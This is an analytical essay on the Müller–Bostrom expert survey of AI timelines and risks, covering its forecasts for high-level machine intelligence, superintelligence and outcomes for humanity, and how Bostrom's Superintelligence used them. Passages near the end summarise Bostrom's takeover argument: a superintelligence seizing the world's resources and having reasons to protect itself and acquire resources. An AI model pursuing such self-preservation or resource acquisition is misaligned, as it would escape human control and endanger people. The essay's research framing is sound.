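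Some respondents may have ticked "no method" to register doubt. Ziemke complained that question 1 had no option for people who doubted that the aim would ever be achieved but weren't certain, and "no method" was the closest option. There were 28 "never" answers for a 90% chance of HLMI, close to the 30 for "no method", but the same people may not have given both answers.

Others may have read the option as saying that no single method would be enough. David Weinbaum expressed that view in his comment, though he did not say which boxes he ticked. Respondents may also have taken "this aim" to mean the field's original goal of intelligent machines, mentioned at the top of the page, instead of HLMI as defined. Some may have ticked the box by mistake.

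These respondents may instead have chosen a very distant year as a polite way of saying "never", but given the published mean, most of them cannot have chosen years anywhere near 5000. If everyone who did not answer "never" gave a year, 163 people gave one for the 50% chance, and the mean was 2081. Even if the other 140 had all answered 2012, the earliest year on the form, these 23 would have averaged about 2500. If the other 140 averaged a more realistic 2050, the 23 would have averaged about 2270.

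Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, which is also weak evidence against the idea that all 30 were firm disbelievers. But they do not say whether they tested this option. Only the missing raw data would show what else these respondents ticked and which years they gave.

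## The dates given for high-level machine intelligence

The survey's most quoted figures come from question 2, about when HLMI would exist. The table gives the medians Müller and Bostrom reported for each group, followed by the median, mean and standard deviation of the pooled answers.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI median | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI median | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
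| EETN median | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 median | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Pooled median | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Pooled mean | 2036 | 2081 | 2183 |
| Pooled standard deviation (years) | 59 | 153 | 396 |

The groups nearly agreed on when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%. Their medians differ by at most four years, compared with ten years for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. The Greek association had the earliest median for a 10% chance and the latest for a 90% chance, which suggests that its members were less certain than the others, not just more sceptical. However, it gave only 26 answers, so a few people could account for this.

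The authors worked out each median separately, so there may be no respondent who actually answered 2022, 2040 and 2075.

### Why the means are so much later

The form accepted years from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers could greatly raise the means. Changing one respondent's answer for a 50% chance from 2040 to 5000 would raise that mean by about 18 years.

The standard deviations show that some people did choose very distant years. A standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, so at least one answer must be about that far away or farther. In the Greek group, the 90% years had a mean of 2292 and a standard deviation of 675 years. The form started at 2012, so nobody could have answered 675 years before the mean, and at least one person must have named a year after 2900.

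The medians are a better guide than the means to what a typical respondent thought. The pooled 50% year has a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation of 153 years, but these don't give a sensible range of dates, since the range would begin in 1928. The means can also reverse the order of the groups. The TOP100 group's median for a 50% chance was ten years later than the AGI group's, but its mean was one year earlier (2072 against 2073). A few very late answers among the AGI respondents would be enough to produce this reversal.

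### What pooling does to the 50% year

The pooled median for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups' medians were eight or ten years later. The AGI group was the largest, but it supplied fewer than half of the responses, so its size alone can't explain the match.

The pooled median was 2040, so at least half of the dated answers were 2040 or earlier. In each of the other three groups, no more than half can have been that early. So either nearly half of the people outside the AGI group answered 2040 or earlier, or many AGI respondents wrote exactly 2040. Both are plausible, since people asked to name a distant year tend to choose a round one. If the answers bunched at 2040 and 2050, a small change in who responded could have moved the pooled median by several years.

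Averaging the four group medians equally gives 2047 instead of 2040, the date that people quote most often. Weighting them by the number of people invited gives 2048. Equal weighting hardly changes the other two columns, where the averages are 2022 and 2077.

There is no particular reason to treat 2047 as the field's true opinion, because nobody knows how much weight a philosophy conference or a Greek professional association should have. There is no better reason to choose 2040, which depends heavily on how many people from one Oxford meeting filled in the form. The seven-year difference is also small compared with the uncertainty respondents expressed, since the pooled medians for a 10% and a 90% chance are 53 years apart.

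The abstract's "2040-2050" is a fair summary of these medians. It also conveys the surprisingly small gap of eight years between the median from a conference with many sceptics of AI and the median from a conference of people trying to build general AI.

The range doesn't show which groups gave the earlier and later dates. The 2040 median comes from the AGI group and from the pooled answers, where that group is the largest, while the two groups chosen without regard to Müller and Bostrom's conferences both gave 2050. The range also covers only the medians, and individual answers were much more spread out, so "2040–2050" is not a margin of error and doesn't mean that most experts expected HLMI to arrive in that decade.

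The abstract gives a single year, 2075, for the 90% chance, even though the group medians range from 2065 to 2093.

### A copying error in the TOP100 row

Readers who want to set the conference groups aside will probably look at the TOP100 group, whose medians are 2024, 2050 and 2070. AI Impacts' page about the survey incorrectly lists them as 2022, 2040 and 2075, a mistake that has circulated for years.

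The wrong figures are identical to the pooled ones in the next row of the table, so someone probably copied that row twice. AI Impacts credits the table to Bostrom's 2014 book. The same wrong row appears in AI Impacts' overview of surveys, *AI Timeline Surveys*, and in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, part of an online discussion of the book.

The error puts the most-cited authors' date for a 50% chance ten years too early. It also makes that date appear identical to the AGI group's, which removes the main evidence that the pooled figure is earlier than mainstream opinion.

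The blog Slate Star Codex gave the correct figure. It was discussing why a 2016 survey of authors at major AI conferences had produced later dates than the pooled 2040. One possible reason was that the 2016 survey asked about "every task" instead of "most human professions". The blogger thought the different mix of respondents was a more likely explanation, and pointed out that the TOP100 group's 2050, unlike the figure in the wrong row, was closer to the new result.

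### Counting the people who answered "never"

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. A mean can't include "never" because it isn't a number, but a median can, because it depends only on the order of the answers and "never" is later than any date.

Suppose there are N answers, of which k are "never". The median of all N then falls at the fraction

N / (2 × (N − k))

of the way through the dated answers. With no "never" answers, this is one half, as usual. The table shows the result for each probability, assuming that everyone either gave a year or ticked "never".

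| Chance of HLMI | Dated answers | "Never" | Where the median of all 170 falls among the dated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 168 | 2 | 51st percentile |
| 50% | 163 | 7 | 52nd percentile |
| 90% | 142 | 28 | 60th percentile |

For the 50% chance, the median moves only three or four places along the list, so 2040 is still about right. For the 90% chance, it moves 14 places. It could remain at 2075 only if the next 14 people had also answered 2075, which is unlikely, so the published figure is almost certainly too early as a median of all respondents. Calculating the exact year would require the raw data, but between 2080 and 2100 seems a reasonable guess.

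The group medians have the same problem, and it could be worse for some groups than others. The chapter gives only the total number of "never" answers. If 10 of the 28 came from the TOP100 group, counting them would move that group's 90% median to the 15th of its 19 dated answers. A large share of "never" answers might also explain why the wait from a 50% to a 90% chance is shorter than the wait from 10% to 50% in the TOP100 medians, but longer in those of the other three groups.

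Most of the 28 people were not saying that HLMI would never exist. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that people will ever build it should give a year for the 50% chance and tick "never" for the 90% chance. If all the respondents answered consistently, the three counts show how likely they thought HLMI was in the end, provided that science continued without major disruption:

- 2 people put the chance below 10%.
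- 5 people put it between 10% and 50%.
- 21 people put it between 50% and 90%.
- 142 people, or 84%, put it at 90% or more.

The abstract's statement that the chance of HLMI rises to nine in ten by 2075 gives the median among respondents who thought it would ever get that high, and one in six did not. Still, 163 out of 170 thought HLMI more likely than not, and the absence of people like Dreyfus probably matters most for this figure.

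### How the dates compare with earlier polls

The earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom describe in the chapter make the survey's dates look less like a settled expert view. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". The chapter gives the answers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, about three fifths of the answers were for 50 years or less, or by 2022.

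Participants were much more sceptical at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, only 4% of respondents ticked "never" when asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI.

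Researchers probably didn't change their minds this much in so short a time. The 2006 question set a far higher standard, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of human intelligence. The 2006 audience was also different and included many prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. The comparison shows how much the result depends on the question and who answers it, though not which poll was closer to the truth.

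The AGI conference in 2009 and the Oxford conference in 2011 are closer comparisons. According to AI Impacts, the medians were 2020, 2040 and 2075 for the first and 2028, 2050 and 2150 for the second. The 2009 figures are almost the same as the pooled ones from 2012–2013, but the 90% year from the 2011 conference is 75 years later than the one from 2009. Both groups were small, so these results show at most that the 90% year varied widely between groups, even among people interested in general AI.

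### The 10% years have passed

All four groups' median years for a 10% chance of HLMI, from 2020 to 2024, have passed without a machine that most people would call HLMI. This doesn't show that the respondents were mistaken, because someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 gives a 90% chance that it won't have arrived by then.

The fact that HLMI had not arrived by 2022 is only weak evidence against the median respondent, who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then. A sceptic who gave it a 1% chance would have put 99% on that outcome, compared with the median respondent's 90%. The evidence therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A reader who had trusted both equally should now put about 52% on the sceptic and 48% on the median respondent.

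The outcome can't show whether the respondents' 10% forecasts are reliable in general, even though many people made similar ones, because they all concern the same event. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 different days, one can check whether it rained on about 10 of them. The survey is more like 170 people forecasting rain for the same afternoon.

A year that passes without HLMI should still change a respondent's forecast a little. Take someone who gave 2022, 2040 and 2075. Once 2022 has passed, the chance of HLMI by 2040 is no longer 50% but

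(50% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 44%.

If the remaining probability is spread evenly between 2040 and 2075, the 50% year moves to about 2044. This assumes that the respondent has learned nothing else about AI since 2012, though there has been a great deal to learn. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of recent progress. AI experts, the general public and forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics had all expected slower progress than occurred.

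The two late answers from the TOP100 group are easier to judge, because their 50% year, 2025, has already passed. A sceptic who gave HLMI a 1% chance by then would have put the probability of its not arriving about twice as high as they did, so its absence is noticeable but far from decisive evidence against them. The figures Müller and Bostrom printed imply a 90% year of 2030 for these two respondents, which will be a much harder test.

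### Today's systems and the survey's definition

The argument that HLMI in the survey's sense exists, or nearly exists, in late 2026 rests mainly on office work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher writes that it is now "very hard to find concrete tasks" that colleagues would confidently say will stay out of AI's reach for long. The researcher offers this as an impression, not a measurement, and it concerns tasks AI will soon be able to do, not whole professions it can carry out now.

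The gap between tasks and professions is easiest to see in software, where METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a human expert would need for them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. The institute's expert panel had expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, so progress was faster than the panel had expected. But a software engineer's job also includes projects that last for weeks, and the measure doesn't cover other professions.

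AI research is another profession in which machines have made much progress. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that these companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a company would probably be able to replace all its human AI researchers with AI during 2027. Both put full automation in the future. However, the forecast compares AI with a team of the world's best researchers, while the survey's standard is only a typical human, so a machine could meet the survey's standard for this profession well before it met the forecast's.

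Manual work is the clearest obstacle. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that robotics is lagging behind other parts of AI, and the survey's definition doesn't exclude plumbers, nurses or cooks. If 40% of professions need a capable body, software without one would have to match typical practitioners in more than five sixths of the rest to reach a majority of all professions.

HLMI in the survey's sense has therefore probably not arrived. But someone who counted only desk-based professions, and judged them task by task, could reasonably argue that it has. The ambiguities in the definition, which in 2012 affected estimates of dates decades away, now affect judgments about whether HLMI already exists.

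Recent forecasts give very different dates for general AI, partly because they define it differently. As of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2033, under a definition that includes robotic abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found a median date of 2050 among its experts in April and May, assuming general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The survey's TOP100 group also gave 2050, but under a different definition. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. This is a much higher standard for office work than the survey's, but it doesn't cover physical work.

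The most recent date for HLMI from a large survey of researchers is still 2047, which Grace and colleagues obtained in October 2023 using their stricter definition, which covers every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still relies on that date.

The year 2030 lies between the pooled medians for a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI as Müller and Bostrom defined it. Someone who had given those two years would have assigned a 40% chance to HLMI arriving between them. Its arrival in 2030 would therefore be consistent with those answers, though many people would say that the respondents had been too cautious.

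## The step to superintelligence and the expected outcome for humanity

For Question 3, respondents estimated how likely superintelligence was within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, choosing each percentage from a menu that started at 0%. Müller and Bostrom published medians for each group, but means and standard deviations only for the pooled answers.

| | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
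|---|---|---|
| PT-AI median | 10% | 60% |
| AGI median | 15% | 90% |
| EETN median | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 median | 5% | 50% |
| Pooled median | 10% | 75% |
| Pooled mean | 19% | 62% |
| Pooled standard deviation (percentage points) | 24 | 35 |

The typical respondent in every group thought superintelligence was unlikely within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The pooled mean for two years is almost twice the median, so a minority must have given much higher estimates. For 30 years, the mean is lower than the median because some respondents gave low estimates.

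Respondents disagreed widely about the 30-year figure. The standard deviation was 35 points, compared with about 29 if answers had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so many people must have answered near one end of the scale or the other. Some of the low answers may have come from people like Bishop, who entered zero because he thought HLMI itself impossible, but there were probably too few of them to change the mean much. If all seven people who ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI had entered zero here, leaving them out would raise the mean only from 62% to about 65%.

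### Whether experts expected superintelligence within 30 years

According to the chapter's abstract, experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This fairly describes the AGI group, where at least half of respondents gave superintelligence within 30 years a probability of 90% or more, but it is wrong for the TOP100 group, whose median was 50%. The Greek and PT-AI medians, 55% and 60%, support the claim only slightly. In the body of the chapter, Müller and Bostrom write more carefully of a "significant probability" of superintelligence within 30 years.

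The pooled median of 75% is higher than the medians of three of the four groups. The four medians average 64%, or 62% when weighted by the number of people invited.

In their closing paragraph, Müller and Bostrom go further and write that the experts think superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades. The survey never asked for a date for superintelligence, but one can estimate it by combining questions 2 and 3. Take a respondent whose answers match the pooled medians. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within 30 years is

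50% × 75% = 37.5%.

HLMI could also arrive after 2040 and still lead to superintelligence by 2070. If the respondent's probabilities are spread evenly between the years they named, this adds about 14 percentage points, bringing the total to just over 50% by 2070. The same calculation gives about two in three by 2070 for the AGI medians, and just under 40% by 2080 for the TOP100 medians. These figures are slightly too low because they leave out waits of more than 30 years. They also assume that the date of HLMI does not affect how soon superintelligence follows. Still, an even chance almost 60 years after the survey is much weaker than "likely" in "a few decades".

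Later surveys of researchers who publish at major AI conferences gave results closer to the TOP100 figure than to the pooled one. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after HLMI, and the median answer was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2023. For two years after HLMI, it was 10% in both surveys. Their definitions of HLMI and of the more advanced AI are both stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, so the step from one to the other may differ in size. Still, all these groups thought a very fast transition was possible but unlikely.

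### The five outcomes

For question 4, on HLMI's long-run impact, the form showed the running total of the five percentages in red until it reached exactly 100%, then in green. The table gives each group's mean for every option, with totals for the two good and the two bad options. Because of rounding, a group's five means do not always add up to 100%.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Both good options | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | Both bad options |
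|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| Pooled | 24% | 28% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 31% |

All four groups gave good outcomes a higher probability than bad ones, though the margin in the PT-AI group was only six points. The AGI group gave the highest probability of catastrophe, but it was also more hopeful than the PT-AI group. The AGI group put 52% on the two extreme outcomes, compared with 28% in the TOP100 group, so its respondents seem to have expected HLMI to change the world more, for better or worse.

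The form probably affected the answers. Someone with no idea what would happen might give each of the five options 20%, and so put 40% on a bad outcome without any particular reason to expect one. The form also accepted only whole percentages, so a respondent who thought the chance of catastrophe was one in ten thousand had to enter 0% or 1%.

People are often unreliable when they estimate small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put, and were much lower when people first saw example odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible to this, but do not rule it out. On its page about the 2016 survey, AI Impacts says that an estimated 5% chance of something close to human extinction deserves special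 attention when it comes from scientists familiar with the project, but could also be a misuse of small probabilities.

Respondents also had to decide which futures were bad, and Sutton objected that people differ about this. In comments PT-AI published, David Davenport wrote that superior machines would more likely than not replace humanity. He called this "probably a good thing" and compared it to the evolutionary step from Neanderthals to modern humans. The form's wording makes this future an existential catastrophe for humanity, but Davenport might well have counted it as a good outcome. Bill Hibbard thought the main danger was a small group of people using AI to dominate everyone else, rather than extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, such domination would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential. Otherwise it would fall under "on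 balance bad".

### What an 18% chance of catastrophe means

The pooled 18% for "extremely bad" is an average probability, as is the survey's 31% for a bad outcome. Some press reports misread the 18% as the share of respondents who expected a catastrophe. Very different sets of opinions can produce the same average, as these three invented groups of five people show.

| Probabilities the five people give | Mean | Median | People who think catastrophe more likely than not |
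|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, 18%, 18%, 18%, 18% | 18% | 18% | 0 of 5 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 45%, 45% | 18% | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| 0%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 80% | 18% | 3% | 1 of 5 |

Müller and Bostrom's table would be the same for all three groups, even though everyone in the first sees a serious risk, most people in the second see none, and one very worried person in the third accounts for nearly all of the average.

The mean limits how many respondents can have given high answers. If the mean is m, the share who gave a probability of t or more cannot exceed m / t. With a mean of 18%, at most 36% of respondents can have given catastrophe a 50% chance or more. In the TOP100 group, where the mean was 8%, at most four of the 29 respondents can have done so. The true numbers may be much lower, even zero.

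In a 1972 poll, Donald Michie asked computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". These answers are not numerical, but they give a better idea of how many people were worried than an average probability does.

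The mean and median can differ substantially on this subject. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, with 2,778 respondents, used almost the same five options, and the mean probability for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the median was 5%. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

The mean can also change when the typical answer does not. It fell from 14% in the 2022 survey to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. Fewer people gave high probabilities, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Comparing only the means could mislead readers into thinking that researchers in general had become much less worried.

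Medians also have a drawback here, because they may not add up to 100%. For the academics in the 2023 survey, the medians for the five outcomes were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%. Müller and Bostrom therefore had a good reason to print means, but they could have printed the medians too, as they did for the dates.

If the pooled answers from 2012–2013 were as skewed as those from 2023, their median would be about 10%, compared with a mean of 18%. This is only a guess, because the earlier respondents were a very different mix of people. Dafoe and Russell later reported that more than half of the TOP100 group gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of at least 15%, so the group's median for a bad outcome was at least that high, compared with a mean of 21%.

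### How far "one in three" depends on the conferences

The abstract's "about one in three" chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome is the pooled 31%, rounded up. No group's figure was close to 31%, as the two conference groups gave 35% and 36% and the other two gave 19% and 21%. The pooled figure is close to one in three because the conferences supplied 68% of the responses.

| Way of combining the groups | Both bad options |
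|---|---|
| Conference groups only (PT-AI and AGI) | 36% |
| Pooled result, as published | 31% |
| Each group weighted equally | 28% |
| Groups weighted by number of people invited | 25% |
| EETN and TOP100 only | 20% |

A reader who distrusts the conference samples would therefore use one in five, rather than one in three, as the probability of a bad outcome. That is still high for a technology the respondents themselves work on.

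The groups disagreed mostly about how likely HLMI was to end in disaster, and much less about the chance of more ordinary harm. Weighted by responses, the mean probability for "extremely bad" was about 22% in the two conference groups and 7% in the other two. The mean for "on balance bad" was 17% in PT-AI and 12% or 13% in each of the other groups.

The TOP100 mean of 8% for "extremely bad" is close to the 9% that Grace and colleagues found in 2023, while the pooled figure of 18% is twice the 2023 result. The TOP100 figure is probably the better guide to what AI researchers in general thought, although it comes from only 29 people.

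### Expertise or self-selection

Müller and Bostrom point out a "notable difference" between the "theoretical" groups, PT-AI and AGI, and the "technical" ones, EETN and TOP100. But most of the AGI group also did technical work, and that group supplied 72 of the 115 "theoretical" responses and gave catastrophe the highest probability of the four groups. The labels are therefore a poor guide to whether people who build AI worry less than people who philosophise about it. The two "theoretical" groups have in common that their members chose to attend a conference about general AI or the philosophy of AI.

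Expertise could still explain the difference, but it could favor either group's view. Researchers who work on practical systems may know better how far these are from anything dangerous. People who have spent years thinking about general AI may have noticed risks that a specialist in, say, machine vision has never needed to consider. Müller and Bostrom did not compare respondents' ratings of their own expertise with their answers about risk, which could have helped to separate these possibilities.

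Self-selection is the simpler explanation, since it could affect views about risk as well as the dates. People who expect general AI to transform the world have more reason to attend a meeting devoted to it, and this could have shaped the AGI list even though few people can have been on it purely because of an interest in risk. Only 7 of the 111 participants attended AGI-Impacts alone, and the rest had chosen a meeting on general AI.

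Opinions about risk may also have affected who replied. The follow-up with non-respondents compared only their dates for HLMI, so there is no check on whether they were more or less worried than the respondents.

The 2023 survey provides some evidence on these explanations. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On questions about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median probability was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues warn that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but people may also think about it because they are already worried. On the broader question about HLMI's impact, which is closer to Müller and Bostrom's, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both groups.

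Seniority made little difference in 2023. Of the respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. The age and standing of the TOP100 group might therefore explain a small part of its lower figure, but probably not most of it.

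The later survey also did more to limit self-selection by worried people. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. She also looked separately at respondents who had discussed the social impacts of such machines a few times at most, and their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5%. Müller and Bostrom's invitation asked what impacts researchers would associate with reaching the field's goals, and it named Bostrom's book. Their survey had no comparable question for separating out people with a special interest in the subject.

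A more recent sample shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, about twice the share of researchers (38%) who gave at least 10% in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI describes the forecasters roughly as junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community.

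Self-selection therefore probably explains more of the contrast than technical skill does. The conference groups could still be right about the future, even if they do not represent the field, since people may go to meetings about general AI because they have heard a good argument that it is dangerous.

### Whether the question was about superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom report these results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but question 4 was about the impact of HLMI and did not mention anything more capable. Similarly, immediately after its sentence about superintelligence, the abstract gives the one-in-three figure as the chance that "this development" turns out badly.

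The two are connected because question 4 asked about the long run, and someone who expects superintelligence to follow HLMI would naturally include its effects. But respondents differed widely over whether it would follow. The answer of someone who doubts it is mostly about a world in which machines do most jobs about as well as people. That person may be thinking of unemployment or inequality, and may never have considered what a superintelligent machine would do.

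The probability that a respondent gives to catastrophe after HLMI combines both possibilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe | S) + P(no S) × P(catastrophe | no S),

where S means that superintelligence eventually follows and every probability assumes that HLMI exists. The survey gives an estimate of the left-hand side. The chance of catastrophe given superintelligence, which the chapter's heading implies, is only one of the terms on the right.

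Dividing each group's mean probability of catastrophe by its median probability of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI gives a rough idea of how dangerous its members thought superintelligence would be. This assumes that catastrophe could come only through superintelligence, and that superintelligence would arrive within those 30 years or not at all.

| Group | Catastrophe, given HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years, given HLMI | Implied catastrophe, given superintelligence |
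|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 18% | 60% | 30% |
| AGI | 24% | 90% | 27% |
| EETN | 6% | 55% | 11% |
| TOP100 | 8% | 50% | 16% |

These figures mix means with medians, and the assumptions are strong. If respondents thought superintelligence would almost certainly arrive eventually, the last column should be close to the first. But under these assumptions, the AGI group's estimate of the danger is less than twice the TOP100 group's, instead of three times as high. Part of their disagreement about catastrophe may have been about whether superintelligence would come.

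## How the results were used in Superintelligence and in public debate

The survey reached a wide audience through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), almost two years before the full chapter on it came out. The book covers the survey in under four pages at the end of its first chapter, after a short history of AI. Most of the book's 260 pages of main text are about what happens once machines reach human level.

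### What Bostrom printed and what he left out

| Part of the survey | In the book | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The four groups and their response rates, in an endnote | The authors' role in the conferences, the double counting, the check on non-respondents |
| Dates for HLMI | Medians for all four groups and combined | Means, standard deviations, "never" answers |
| Step to superintelligence | Medians for the TOP100 group and combined | The other three groups, the question's wording |
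| Outcome for humanity | A bar chart for the TOP100 group and combined | The other three groups, the 31% for a bad outcome |

In the main text, Bostrom doesn't mention that he ran the survey himself. He writes of "a series of recent surveys" of expert communities and names his paper with Müller only in an endnote. In another endnote, he describes two of the polls as taken at academic conferences but doesn't say that he and Müller had organised or hosted them. Those conferences supplied 68% of the responses.

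*Superintelligence* gives the combined figure for superintelligence within 30 years, 75%, and the TOP100 group's figure, 50%. Bostrom leaves out the AGI group's 90%, so readers can't see why the combined figure is so much higher than the TOP100 group's.

Two changes of wording make the results seem to describe more capable machines than the questionnaire described. Bostrom expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", the kind of phrase he and Müller had avoided in the questionnaire, and the 2016 paperback keeps it. He also labels the answers to question 3 "superintelligence", although his definition of that word sets a higher standard than the question did. A reader who applies that definition to the 75% figure will think the respondents expected more than they did.

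The chart of outcomes shows what Bostrom calls renormalised medians. The medians for the five options need not add up to 100%, so he scaled them until they did. If the medians are m₁ to m₅, the share for option i is

mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅).

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, for example, the academics' medians add up to 75%, so scaling them to total 100% would raise "extremely bad" from 5% to about 7%. Even so, Bostrom's chart probably makes catastrophe look less likely than the chapter's table of means does.

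Bostrom warns in an endnote that the means differ significantly, and gives means for "extremely bad" of 7.6% for the TOP100 group and 17.2% for all respondents. The chapter gives 8% and 18%, and rounding explains only the first difference. Weighting the chapter's four group means by number of responses gives 17.0%, so the book's 17.2% is probably closer to the true average than the 18% that newspapers and websites later quoted. The 31% for both bad options combined is about right with either figure.

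### Bostrom's caveats and his own forecast

Bostrom tells readers to take the dates with "some grains of salt", because the samples were small and may not represent experts in general. Earlier in the chapter, he gives a reason to distrust such dates altogether, suggesting that forecasters like to place radical change about twenty years away. That is soon enough to attract attention and distant enough to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet picture. He adds that it may also be about as long as the rest of a forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

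Bostrom is less careful when he writes that the results agree with other surveys. His endnote points mainly to the polls from the 2009 and 2011 conferences. Their medians for a 50% chance fit, but the 2011 group's median year for a 90% chance was 75 years later than the combined figure in the book. He doesn't mention the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary poll, whose respondents were far more sceptical. Its question set a higher standard and the organisers had not published the results, but it is still the best evidence that a different audience could have given a very different answer.

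As further support, Bostrom quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the three probabilities. Nilsson defined HLMI as the ability to do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people. Bostrom considers these dates fairly typical of many experts' views, but stresses that some experts confidently expect HLMI between 2020 and 2040, while others are sure that it is indefinitely far off or will never come.

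Bostrom disagrees with the survey's respondents about dates, superintelligence and outcomes. He thinks the medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates", and that a 10% chance of having no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, is too low. His own 90% year must therefore be after 2100, later than the median 90% year of any of the four groups. Counting the "never" answers, which the published averages exclude, would also push the dates later, though Bostrom doesn't mention them.

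Bostrom also thinks superintelligence is more likely to follow soon after HLMI than the respondents did, and that an extremely good or extremely bad outcome is somewhat more likely than anything in between. On these two questions he is closest to the AGI group, which gave the two extremes a combined probability of 52%.

Bostrom draws what he calls a weak conclusion from all this: it may be reasonable to believe that human-level AI has a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, that superintelligence might follow fairly soon after, and that extremely good or extremely bad outcomes have a significant chance. At the very least, he writes, the topic is "worth a closer look".

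### What the book's argument needs from the survey

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough in AI is near, or that anyone can predict precisely when it will come. He finds it only "somewhat likely" that human-level AI will arrive this century.

The outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reduces his reasoning to the thesis that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. The main premises, none of which is about what experts believe, are that a superintelligence could gain control of the world's resources, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that a wide range of goals would give a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

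The survey supports only one step in Bostrom's argument, the claim that human-level AI is possible soon enough to be worth planning for. He has other support for that claim, such as the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. This puts an upper limit on how hard the task can be, although he concedes that the limit may be far beyond what engineers can do.

The survey gives Bostrom little support for the later steps of his argument. The most-cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI at 5%, and their mean probability of catastrophe was about 8%. Anyone who treated these respondents as authorities would have to doubt Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of an intelligence explosion. He therefore has to argue for that view despite the survey answers he prints in his first chapter.

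Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had organised AGI-Impacts with Bostrom, thought the case for paying careful attention to superintelligence depended very little on forecasts. In his reconstruction of the argument in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), even a 1% chance that human-level AI is near would justify that attention, provided that superintelligence would follow and would probably go badly. He accepts that superintelligence could follow quickly but thinks Bostrom tends to show that a terrible outcome is possible and then treat it as likely. Better estimates of when human-level AI will arrive would therefore not settle their disagreement, which is about outcomes.

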